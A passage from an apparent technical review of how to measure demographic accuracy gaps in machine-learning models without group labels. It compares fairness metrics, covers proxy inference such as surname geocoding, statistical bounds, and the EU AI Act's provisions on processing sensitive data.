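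Demelius and colleagues also found that different measures of demographic gaps can give conflicting results. On Adult, private training widened the difference in accuracy between men and women but not the difference in AUC, and on ACSEmployment it did the opposite. Some of the apparent conflict between the 2019 results and the X-ray results may therefore come from the choice of measure.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) tests one method on both kinds of gap. In its version of MNIST, the "protected feature" is the digit. The method, which stops the clipping limit from shrinking too far, raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points on both MNIST and a dataset of clothing photographs, compared with clipping that had no such floor. On the Adult data, it improved accuracy for both men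 and women. On a Dutch dataset for predicting occupations, it did slightly better than the other methods tested for men and about the same for women. A large gain for the worst class therefore doesn't imply a similar gain for the worse-served sex, though some of the difference may be because the image models were neural networks and the other two were much simpler.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

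The best evidence for using classes comes from the slightly different problem of choosing between versions of a model. Developers usually have many versions and want the one that does best on its worst-served group. Without group labels, they need another way to choose.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, using 20 training methods. They applied various rules for deciding when to stop training, none of which used group labels. They then compared the worst-group accuracy that each rule achieved with the best that was possible for the same model. The figures below are the average shortfalls, in percentage points, for three of the rules:

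| Dataset | Highest worst-class accuracy | Smallest class gap | Highest overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3.2 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 5.0 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| NICO++ (photographs in 60 classes) | 5.3 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
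| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 2.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 rules on 10 of the 12 datasets. It worked very well on MIMICNotes, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, where the groups consist of patients. It was least successful on CXRMultisite, NICO++ and CelebA, where the shortfalls varied a lot from model to model, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points on CXRMultisite.

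The class gap was a worse guide for choosing a model. On NICO++, choosing the model with the smallest class gap lost 27.2 points, far more than choosing by overall accuracy. This is probably because a model can have a small gap by being about equally bad at every class, which is easy early in training. A developer who has only class labels should therefore choose by worst-class accuracy rather than the gap.

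In the CelebA dataset, high accuracy on a class can hide low accuracy on a group within it. The task is to predict whether someone has blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training images. Most blond people in the dataset are women, so a model can identify most blond people while missing many of the blond men.

Class labels were also a poor replacement for group labels in training. Some of the methods give more weight to the worst-served groups, and without group labels they can only do this for classes. One of them, GroupDRO, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on CelebA with group labels for both training and model selection, but 68.3% with class labels alone.

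The way this benchmark defines groups also gives a reason to expect worst-class accuracy to do well. Where group labels exist, Yang and colleagues define a group by an attribute and a class together, such as blond men. Each class is made up of these groups, so accuracy on the worst group can't exceed accuracy on the worst class. Raising worst-class accuracy therefore raises the upper limit on worst-group accuracy.

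No such ceiling exists for a whole demographic group, such as all women. Model A is 80% accurate on its worst class and 60% accurate on women. Model B is 65% accurate on its worst class and 80% accurate on both men and women. By the benchmark's definition, worst-group accuracy is 60% for model A and 65% for model B, so they look about equally flawed, although only model A is less accurate on women than on men.

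The result is still useful to a developer who has no group labels and must choose between versions of a model. But an auditor can't use worst-class accuracy to estimate how large the demographic gap is or which group is worst served.

### Compressed and adversarially trained models

Around the same time, researchers who study model compression began reporting class gaps as a fairness measure. Compression makes a model small enough to run on a phone or in a car, for instance by removing some of its connections. In *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) defined "model fairness" as the class gap, the highest class error rate minus the lowest. They warned that this measure can depend too much on one unusual class.

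The results show why overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a compressed model. Compression lowered one model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92.5% to 90.5%, but it changed the model's predictions for 657 of the 10,000 test images. The compressed model misclassified 381 images that the original had gotten right, and correctly classified roughly 180 that the original had gotten wrong. If the new errors fell mainly on one group of people, it would be hard to tell from a 2-point drop in overall accuracy.

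Joseph et al. mention ethnic discrimination in face and speech recognition as a possible consequence of compression, but they tested it on everyday photographs and brain scans and didn't compare demographic groups. Research on adversarial training, in which models learn from deliberately altered images, has the same limitation. Benz et al. and Tian et al. showed that some classes are much easier to attack than others, but they compared categories such as cats and cars. To measure the effect on demographic groups, a researcher could compare a gender classifier's accuracy by race on FairFace before and after compression or adversarial training.

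## Comparing the gap with demographic parity and equalized odds

A researcher comparing a gender classifier's results across races on FairFace can use the accuracy gap, demographic parity and equalized odds. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and simple algebra shows when they will.

### How accuracy depends on the base rate

Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and TNR for its true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate (FPR). A share b of the group are positives, and the model is right about a share TPR of them. The rest are negatives, and the model is right about a share TNR of those. So

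accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × TNR

The group's selection rate, the share of its members who get a positive prediction, uses the same quantities:

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)

Because accuracy averages the two rates, a model can be equally accurate for two groups while making opposite kinds of mistakes. Suppose it picks job applicants to interview, with 1,000 applicants in each group, half of them qualified:

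| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| True negative rate | 70% | 90% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 50 | 150 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 150 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |

The accuracy gap is zero, but a qualified applicant from group 2 is three times as likely to be rejected as one from group 1. The two groups' selection rates differ by 20 percentage points, and so do their true positive rates.

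### A model that always gives the same answer

A model can also have an accuracy gap while satisfying both demographic parity and equalized odds. If a model predicts "no" for everyone, its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group, so it meets both criteria. It is right about all the negatives and none of the positives, so its accuracy in a group with base rate b is 1 − b, and the accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates.

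Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, ended up with a model like this by accident. They trained it to recognise whether people in photographs had bangs, and it answered "no bangs" for all 6,880 test faces. They also trained two debiased versions, using one or two other facial attributes in place of sex. Their published counts give these differences between men and women, in percentage points:

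| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no bangs" | 10.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debiased with one attribute | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| Debiased with two attributes | 0.1 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the existing measures fail here and propose Overall Performance Equality instead. Its formula counts every mistake twice and then halves the total, so it is the accuracy gap under another name.

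The accuracy gap flagged the useless model only because 25% of the women and 14% of the men had bangs. If the shares had been equal, the accuracy gap would have been zero as well. The model's recall of zero shows the problem much more directly.

The last row is stranger, with almost no accuracy gap despite a 12.9-point difference in recall. The difference in accuracy between any two groups g and h splits exactly into three parts, where a bar means the average of the two groups:

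a_g − a_h = b̄ × (TPR_g − TPR_h) + (1 − b̄) × (TNR_g − TNR_h) + (b_g − b_h) × (mean TPR − mean TNR)

For women minus men, the parts are +2.5, 0.0 and −2.4 points. The model finds a larger share of the women's bangs, which raises its accuracy for women by 2.5 points. But it is worse at recognising bangs than at recognising their absence, and bangs are more common among women, which lowers its accuracy for them by 2.4 points. Accuracy is nearly equal for women and men because these two effects happen to cancel. The recall difference is almost five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

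### Can accuracy parity and equalized odds hold together?

Under equalized odds the first two parts are zero, which leaves

accuracy gap = |b_g − b_h| × |TPR − TNR|

The section on class gaps already used this formula, because its condition that each class have the same recall in every group is equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* derives the formula in terms of the two error rates.

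A model that satisfies equalized odds has no accuracy gap if the base rates are equal across groups, or if its true positive rate equals its true negative rate. For example, a model that correctly classifies 95% of positives and 95% of negatives is 95% accurate for every group, whatever the base rates.

*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026), the latest version of the paper on toxic posts, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. By its Theorem 1, the two requirements can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts at random. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease use this result to argue against equalized odds.

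The appendix correctly derives the condition TPR + FPR = 1 but wrongly describes it as equivalent to random prediction. Because FPR is 1 − TNR, the condition only means that TPR = TNR. A model that guesses at random predicts "yes" equally often for positives and negatives, so its TPR equals its FPR. Both conditions hold only when TPR and FPR are 50%, as in a coin toss. The 95% model satisfies the appendix's condition, yet its predictions are far from random.

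Their own numerical example comes very close to being a counterexample. It has 200 posts for each of two groups, with half of the posts about group A and a tenth about group B:

| | Targeted posts found | Other posts wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equalized odds, group A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 73% |
| Equalized odds, group B | 16 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 71% | 23% |
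| Accuracy parity, group A | 77 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 77% | 77% |
| Accuracy parity, group B | 15 of 20 | 41 of 180 | 77% | 27% |

In the first pair of rows, the formula gives a gap of 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 points, as it should. The second pair nearly satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rates of 77% and 75% and false positive rates of 23.0% and 22.8%. The match could hardly be closer, because 77% of 20 posts is 15.4, which is not a whole number of posts.

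Gupta and colleagues also worry that equalized odds produces so many false alarms for group B that a toxicity detector trained on these labels would learn the wrong patterns. The worry is reasonable, but accuracy parity barely helps. Of the posts flagged as being about group B, 23% really are under equalized odds and 27% under accuracy parity. Both percentages are low mainly because few posts are about group B.

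Their Theorem 2 concerns a measure that sums the differences in false positive and false negative rates. That measure is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, so the 95% model is a counterexample to this theorem too. The proof ends with an equation that supposedly requires equal base rates, but both sides equal the size of group A times the size of group B, so it holds for any base rates.

As experimental evidence, Gupta and colleagues say that a rival loss gives worse results for small groups. That loss equalizes only false negative rates, which is half of equalized odds. Balanced accuracy for Native American targets was 73.9% with the rival loss and 79.0% with the loss they propose. But it was 65.0% with the ordinary loss, so the rival loss also helped this group considerably.

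Other work supports the view that equalized odds and accuracy parity are compatible. Defrance and De Bie checked all 35 three-way combinations of seven fairness requirements when base rates differ. Only five are possible by their definition, and one of these combines equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, which Gupta and colleagues cite as their source for accuracy parity, states that a model can achieve both.

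It also comes close to doing so on real data. In the Adult dataset, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. The method in that paper gives errors on high and low earners equal weight and trains the model to hide people's sex within each income class. At its strongest setting, it reduced the accuracy gap almost to zero and kept the equalized odds difference small. The other methods tested had accuracy gaps of about 12 points.

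This raised the total error on Adult. A model usually has TPR = TNR at only one threshold, and that threshold may be a bad choice when positives are rare. In the example of toxic posts, a model that never named group B would be 90% accurate for that group, compared with 77% under accuracy parity. On COMPAS, where the base rates are 40% and 53%, the method lost less accuracy than its rivals did. The two requirements are therefore in tension when base rates differ, but the loss of accuracy varies a lot and needn't make the model useless.

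### What each combination requires

A different pair of requirements, demographic parity and equalized odds, does lead to random prediction when base rates differ. Under equalized odds, the selection rates of groups g and h differ by |b_g − b_h| × |TPR − FPR|, where b_g and b_h are the groups' base rates. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so TPR must equal FPR, which makes the predictions unrelated to the true answers within either group. Defrance and De Bie also count this combination among the five possible ones, because their definition requires only that the numbers can vary, not that the model be useful.

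| Requirements met together | What this takes when base rates differ |
| --- | --- |
| Equalized odds and accuracy parity | TPR = TNR |
| Equalized odds and demographic parity | TPR = FPR, so the predictions are uninformative |
| Demographic parity and accuracy parity | Different error rates in the two groups, or a coin toss |
| All three | A coin toss, with every rate at 50% |

For the third row, take two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first and 30 in the second. A model can select 40 people from each group and be 80% accurate for both. To do this, it has to reject 15 of the 50 qualified applicants in the first group (30%) but only 5 of the 30 in the second (17%). An employer could truthfully report equal selection rates and equal accuracy, but qualified people in the first group would still have good reason to complain about their higher rejection rate.

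### How often the measures disagree in practice

The algebra shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) set out to measure this for FaceNet and ArcFace, two face recognition models that judge whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names into A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z.

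Alsayed's Fairness Disagreement Index compares accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, two at a time. For each pair, it averages how differently the two measures score and rank the four groups, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. An index of zero means perfect agreement. Across a range of thresholds, the index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, which he interprets as substantial disagreement. He doesn't count how often the accuracy gap and the other measures ranked the two models differently.

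There are serious problems with these results. Alsayed gives figures for each group at one threshold:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The groups rank in the same order, from best served to worst, in all three columns. The published formula still gives this table an index of about 0.9, because it doesn't adjust for the fact that higher values are better for accuracy but worse for error rates. If we replace accuracy with the overall error rate, the index falls to 0.02. The high values in the study may therefore come mostly from this mismatch.

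The accuracies are also impossible. Accuracy has to lie between the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which are 0.94 and 0.90 for the last group, so it can't be 0.83. The other three rows have the same problem.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, provide much better data. They trained image classifiers with 13 methods for reducing bias, repeated every experiment ten times and reported five fairness measures, including the accuracy gap. All five measures were positively correlated, so they conclude that a method that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

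But they calculated those correlations across all their datasets together. Gaps between age groups, for instance, were far larger than gaps between races on nearly every measure, and such differences produce a positive correlation even if different methods score best on different measures. A developer choosing a method for one dataset needs to know whether the measures rank the methods in the same order on that dataset.

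The table uses the published averages to count the pairs of methods that the accuracy gap ranked in the opposite order from each of two other measures, leaving out ties. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

| Task | Opposite order from the equalized odds difference | Opposite order from the selection rate difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
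| Blond hair in CelebA, men and women | 16 of 78 pairs (21%) | 11 of 78 pairs (14%) |
| Gender in UTKFace, by race | 29 of 76 pairs (38%) | 35 of 75 pairs (47%) |

The accuracy gap was almost no guide to differences in selection rates between races, because rankings by the two measures disagreed on close to the same share of pairs as unrelated rankings would, which is about half. Chance explains some of this disagreement, because most of the accuracy gaps by race were below 2 points.

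Chance can't explain the result for adversarial training, which here means training a model to ignore the sensitive attribute. On UTKFace by race, it had an accuracy gap of only 0.9 points but an equalized odds difference of 23.4 points. The model predicted one gender 24 points more often for one racial group than for the other, so in that group it correctly identified more people of that gender but also mislabelled more people of the other gender. As with the job applicants, the two effects almost cancelled out in the accuracy. A simpler method, discarding training images until the subgroups were the same size, had about the same accuracy gap (1.0 points) but an equalized odds difference of only 2.1 points, so the two methods would look equally fair by accuracy alone.

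Yang, Jiang and colleagues advise against relying on the accuracy gap because its values are usually small and don't separate methods well. They prefer the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, which seems right for a yes/no task like this one.

Gaps on different measures are hard to compare because a 5-point gap in accuracy is not equivalent to a 5-point gap in selection rate. *MIFair* (2026) addresses this by expressing every kind of bias as mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. On the Adult dataset, the untreated model was less biased in accuracy than in selection rates. Reducing bias by one definition could increase it by another.

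### Which harms each measure suits

All three measures need group labels. They differ in whether they need true outcomes and in what kind of harm they detect:

| Measure | True outcomes needed? | Harm it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gap | Yes | Worse service for some groups, where all errors are about equally bad |
| Demographic parity | No | Unequal shares of something desirable |
| Equalized odds | Yes, with enough positives and negatives in each group | Unequal exposure to a particular kind of error |

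The accuracy gap is most useful when no class is the "positive" one, as with a voice assistant that recognises twenty commands. Equalized odds would require comparing 380 error rates between groups, because each command can be mistaken for nineteen others, and many of those rates would be estimated from only a few recordings.

Equalized odds can also miss a real difference in service. Suppose the assistant recognises each command equally well for everyone, but older users mostly ask for the commands it handles badly. It satisfies equalized odds, and older users still get more wrong answers. Only the accuracy gap shows this. (It doesn't show that the developers did anything wrong, since even the best possible model can be less accurate for a group whose cases are harder.)

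For jobs, loans and other things people want, the main argument for demographic parity is that the recorded outcomes may be unfair. If an employer trains a model on managers' past ratings, and the managers underrated women, a model that copies the managers perfectly will have no accuracy gap and will satisfy equalized odds. Its selection rates will still differ between men and women, which is a reason to examine the ratings.

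Demographic parity is also connected to employment law. US guidelines include a "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The hiring model with no accuracy gap fails this rule because its 40% selection rate for one group is only two-thirds of the 60% rate for the other. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that the US law on lending discrimination doesn't adopt this rule, and that the popular limit of a 10-point difference in selection rates is only a research convention.

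Demographic parity ignores whether the people selected are qualified. An employer could satisfy it by choosing the best-qualified men and picking the same proportion of women at random. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on hiring software, warns that selection rates can hide differences in errors, and that training for demographic parity often increases violations of equalized odds.

Equalized odds is the natural choice when misses and false alarms harm people in different ways and the recorded outcomes are reliable, as in screening for a disease that a biopsy can confirm. It keeps the two error rates separate, so nobody has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* notes that researchers can also examine equalized odds on each group's ROC curve, which shows how both rates change with the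 threshold.

If people can agree on the costs, there is a more direct option, which is to calculate the average harm per person in each group:

harm = (cost of a miss) × b × (1 − TPR) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)

When both costs are 1, this is the error rate, so the accuracy gap is the special case in which the two mistakes are equally bad. The earlier comparison of misses and false alarms on toxic posts also weighted them equally.

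For a yes/no task, researchers can leave the choice of measure to readers by reporting each group's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, as Majumdar and colleagues did for bangs. Readers can then calculate the accuracy gap, demographic parity and equalized odds, and weight each type of error as they think right.

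## Collecting or inferring the missing demographic labels

An organisation with no record of people's race or sex can do more than compare classes, scanners or clusters. It can ask a sample of the people in its test set for their race or sex, or estimate it from names, addresses or photographs. It can also leave the labels missing and calculate how large the demographic gap could be. Asking is usually best where possible, and it takes fewer people than one might expect.

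### Labelling a test sample

Only the people in the test need demographic labels, so a researcher can check a model trained on a million unlabelled records with a few thousand labelled ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

people, where a₁ and a₂ are the true accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 keeps the risk of missing a real difference at 20%. For a gap of 5 points, this gives:

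| True accuracies | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 70% and 65% | about 1,370 |

To detect a gap between 90% and 85% accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs demographic labels for about 1,370 people, split equally between the two groups. If the group with 85% accuracy makes up only a tenth of the data and the researcher picks people at random, the total rises to about 4,300, of whom about 430 belong to the smaller group.

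The researcher can save effort by using surnames or districts to guess who belongs to the smaller group, and asking a larger share of those people for their demographic labels. The researcher then has to weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Otherwise, people whose surnames or districts are typical of the smaller group would count for too much.

Some people will decline to answer demographic questions. The researcher can partly check whether they differ from those who agree by comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups, since the test set has the correct label for everyone's outcome. If the model is right about 92% of those who answered and 84% of those who declined, the subgroup accuracy gap measured among those who answered may well not hold for the whole test set. Equal accuracies would be reassuring, though not conclusive.

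Asking people for their demographic information isn't an option when the records are anonymous, the law forbids the question, or a group doesn't have several hundred members to ask.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

A proxy attribute is a recorded or inferred variable that stands in for the missing one. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, note that people use proxies widely in healthcare, finance and politics. The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines what a surname suggests about someone's race with what their address suggests. With invented numbers for one borrower, it goes like this:

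1. Look up the surname in a census table. Suppose that 40% of people with this surname are Black, 55% are White and 5% belong to other groups.
2. Look up the neighbourhood, and find what share of each group's national population lives there. Suppose that it is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 2 in every 100,000 others.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, which gives 0.40 × 6 = 2.40, 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.
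4. Divide each result by their total, 3.05. The borrower has a 79% chance of being Black, an 18% chance of being White and a 3% chance of belonging to another group.

Bayes' rule combines surname and address to estimate race, using P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race). This formula is exact only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. That condition fails when, for example, people who share a surname come from one immigrant community and live near one another.

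The researcher can assign each borrower to the most probable group or divide each borrower among the groups by probability, so that one might count as 0.79 of a Black borrower and 0.18 of a White one. Either way, errors in the inferred labels affect the measured accuracy gap.

### How wrong labels change the gap

Take 1,000 Black people and 1,000 White people, and a model that is right about 800 and 900 of them, so that the true gap is 10 points. A proxy puts 200 people from each group in the wrong one. What happens to the gap depends on who those people are:

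| Whom the proxy mislabels | Model correct for mislabelled Black people | Model correct for mislabelled White people | Accuracy, "Black" group | Accuracy, "White" group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical members of each group | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 82% | 88% |
| Well-served Black people, badly served White people | 190 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 76% | 94% |
| Badly served Black people, well-served White people | 110 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 88% | 82% |

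When the mislabelled people are typical of their true group, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because each inferred group is a mixture. The inferred "Black" group is 80% Black and the inferred "White" group is 20% Black, so the measured gap is 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) times the true gap. A researcher who knows those two shares can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the 10 points.

A model that works badly in certain neighbourhoods, whoever lives there, could produce the exaggerated 18-point gap. A proxy based on addresses labels White residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black, and Black residents of mostly White ones as White, so the measured gap is partly a difference between neighbourhoods. With the opposite pattern of errors, White people falsely appear to be the worse-served group.

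The proxy is 80% accurate in every row of the table, so a researcher can't tell from its accuracy which row applies. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* describes a similar 2021 finding by Awasthi and colleagues that a more accurate attribute classifier doesn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate of bias.

Using probabilities instead of firm labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the mislabelled people are typical, and that the method gives everyone in the "Black" group an 80% chance of being Black and everyone in the "White" group a 20% chance. The weighted accuracies are

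Black: 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 88 = 83.2%

White: 0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 88 = 86.8%

and the gap is 3.6 points, even smaller than before. This figure would be right if accuracy depended on names and addresses but not on race as such. The 10-point figure, from dividing by 0.6, is right if accuracy depends on race but not on names and addresses. I would be wary of any audit that gives only one of the two.

A bigger dataset doesn't remove the bias from inferred labels either. With 680 self-reported labels in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Inferring labels for 100,000 people would make the standard error much smaller, but the estimated gap would still be 4 points too small or 8 points too large, as in the table. Inference is therefore most useful together with a labelled sample, which can be used to measure the model's accuracy for people the proxy misclassifies. Without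 such a sample, inference is better for deciding where to look for a gap than for measuring its size.

When training a model, *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* keeps only the people whose race or sex the proxy can infer with confidence, on the reasoning that they are easier to discriminate against. If that is right, an audit limited to such people would tend to overstate the gap for everyone else.

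### Labels from photographs

A face classifier can infer the missing labels from photographs, but its accuracy also differs between groups, which can distort the measured gap. The race classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace recognised only 24.7% of Latino faces. Suppose an auditor runs it on photographs of 9,000 White people and 1,000 Latino people. It would correctly label 247 of the Latino people, and if it also labelled 3% of the White people as Latino, that would add 270, so more than half of the "Latino" group would be White. If the remaining Latino people were labelled White, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 4, even if the classifier's errors were unrelated to the audited model's accuracy.

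Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, make this kind of labelling much easier because nobody has to train a classifier first. But the six that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested had near-zero accuracy for some racial groups. A group that the labelling model almost never recognises drops out of the audit, so the auditor sees no gap for it. The same can happen when the model refuses to label most of a group.

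Inferring labels from photographs also makes the labelling model's errors more likely to coincide with those of the model under audit. A blurry or badly lit face is hard for both models, so people who are mislabelled often get wrong predictions too. An auditor should have people label a few hundred of the photographs used in the audit and calculate the labelling model's error rate for each group, rather than rely on error rates published for cleaner photographs.

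### Bounds instead of a single figure

A researcher who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the largest and smallest gap that the data allow. The hospital's model made 909 correct predictions and 91 errors. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority, but the hospital doesn't know which 200. If all 91 errors fell on them, the model would be 54.5% accurate for the minority and 100% accurate for everyone else. If none did, it would be 100% accurate for the minority and 88.6% accurate for everyone else. The model could therefore be anywhere from 45.5 points less accurate for the minority to 11.4 points more accurate, based on the totals alone.

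A second dataset can narrow this range, even if nobody can match its records to individual patients. Suppose that a separate survey shows how many minority patients each site scanned on each type of scanner:

| Scanner and site | Patients | Errors | Minority patients | Fewest errors on minority patients | Most errors on minority patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New at North | 450 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
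| Old at North | 50 | 22 | 48 | 20 | 22 |
| New at South | 350 | 37 | 122 | 0 | 37 |
| Old at South | 150 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 91 | 200 | 20 | 79 |

The model was right about only 28 patients on North's old scanners, so it must have been wrong about at least 20 of the 48 minority patients there. Adding up the columns, it is between 1.1 and 38.0 points less accurate for the minority. The range is wide, but it settles who is worse served without a single patient's ethnicity on record. (If the survey covers only a sample of patients, its own margin of error widens the range further.)

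If we assume that accuracy on each type of scanner at each site is the same for minority and other patients, we get a single answer of 11 points. The probability-weighted estimate relies on the same assumption, which can't be tested with the two datasets. According to Bharti and colleagues, Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed in 2022 that proxies usually can't determine a disparity exactly, and derived the tightest possible bounds for several fairness measures.

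Bharti and colleagues produced bounds for two newer requirements on a model's predicted probabilities. Here f is the predicted probability, Y is the true answer (1 or 0), g is group membership (1 for members, 0 for everyone else), and E is the average over everyone.

- Multiaccuracy requires |E[g × (f − Y)]| ≤ α for every group in a chosen collection. On average, predictions are neither much too high nor much too low for any of the groups.
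- Multicalibration applies the same idea at each level of prediction. For each value v that f can take, find |E[g × (f − Y) | f = v]|, and average the results over the model's predictions. That average must be at most α for every group. Among members given a 30% risk of disease, about 30% should have it.

Suppose a model gives half of a group a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk, when the true rate is 30% in both halves. The errors cancel, so the model is perfectly multiaccurate for that group. But it is not multicalibrated, because every prediction is 20 points off. Neither requirement is the same as accuracy parity, because a model can be well calibrated for two groups and still be right more often about the one whose cases are easier to predict.

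To find the bound, a researcher needs to know only how often the proxy is wrong about membership, err(ĝ), and the model's mean squared error, MSE(f). For a true group g and its proxy ĝ,

violation for g ≤ violation for ĝ + min(err(ĝ), √(MSE(f) × err(ĝ)))

Using the proxy instead of the true group changes the average only through the people the proxy mislabels. No prediction can be off by more than 1, so the change can't exceed the share of people mislabelled. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and gives a tighter limit when the model's mean squared error is smaller than the proxy's error rate. Unlike the correction that divides by 0.6, this limit doesn't assume that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

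The limit can still be very loose. Suppose that MSE(f) is 0.064, the proxy is wrong about 10% of people, and the multiaccuracy violation for the proxy group is 0.01. The bound is then 0.01 + √(0.064 × 0.10) = 0.09. It applies to an average over everyone, with people outside the group counted as zero, so for a group that makes up 20% of people, the average prediction could be off by as much as 0.09/0.20 = 45 percentage points. If the proxy is wrong about only 1% of people, the limit falls to about 18 points.

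Small groups are harder to measure with a proxy. If a group makes up 2% of people, a proxy that never assigns anyone to it is still 98% accurate, and the bound then allows predictions for the group to be off by 100 points.

The same algebra works for accuracy if we replace f − Y with the model's score on each patient (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its overall accuracy. If the hospital's proxy mislabels 1% of patients, and the model's accuracy on the proxy group equals its overall accuracy, then its accuracy on a true group of 200 patients must be within 4.5 points of its overall accuracy. If the proxy mislabels 5%, the limit is 23 points.

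Bounds are better than a single figure when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, because a developer can go ahead if even the worst case is acceptable. But a bad worst case doesn't prove that the model is unfair. The proxy's error rate also has to come from people similar to those in the evaluation data, since a rate measured on voters in one state may be wrong for patients in another.

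### Training without labels still needs labels for testing

Most methods for training fair models without demographic labels have been tested on data that include them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose between models without using group labels, but needed those labels to find out which selection rule had worked. Majumdar and colleagues trained without using sex labels, then compared the results for men and women.

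This is sensible research practice, but a developer whose data have no labels can't repeat the check and has to trust that what worked on a benchmark will also work on their own data. That is risky, because methods that aim to help whichever unknown group is worst off often fail to help particular disadvantaged groups, according to *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*.

### The law in late 2026

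European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not on the list. The 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems (those that develop them or put them on the market) process such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader one.

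The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
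- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European data protection authorities had asked in January to keep the "strictly necessary" test, the National Law Review reported, and the test stayed. The new paragraph doesn't require anyone it covers to look for bias.

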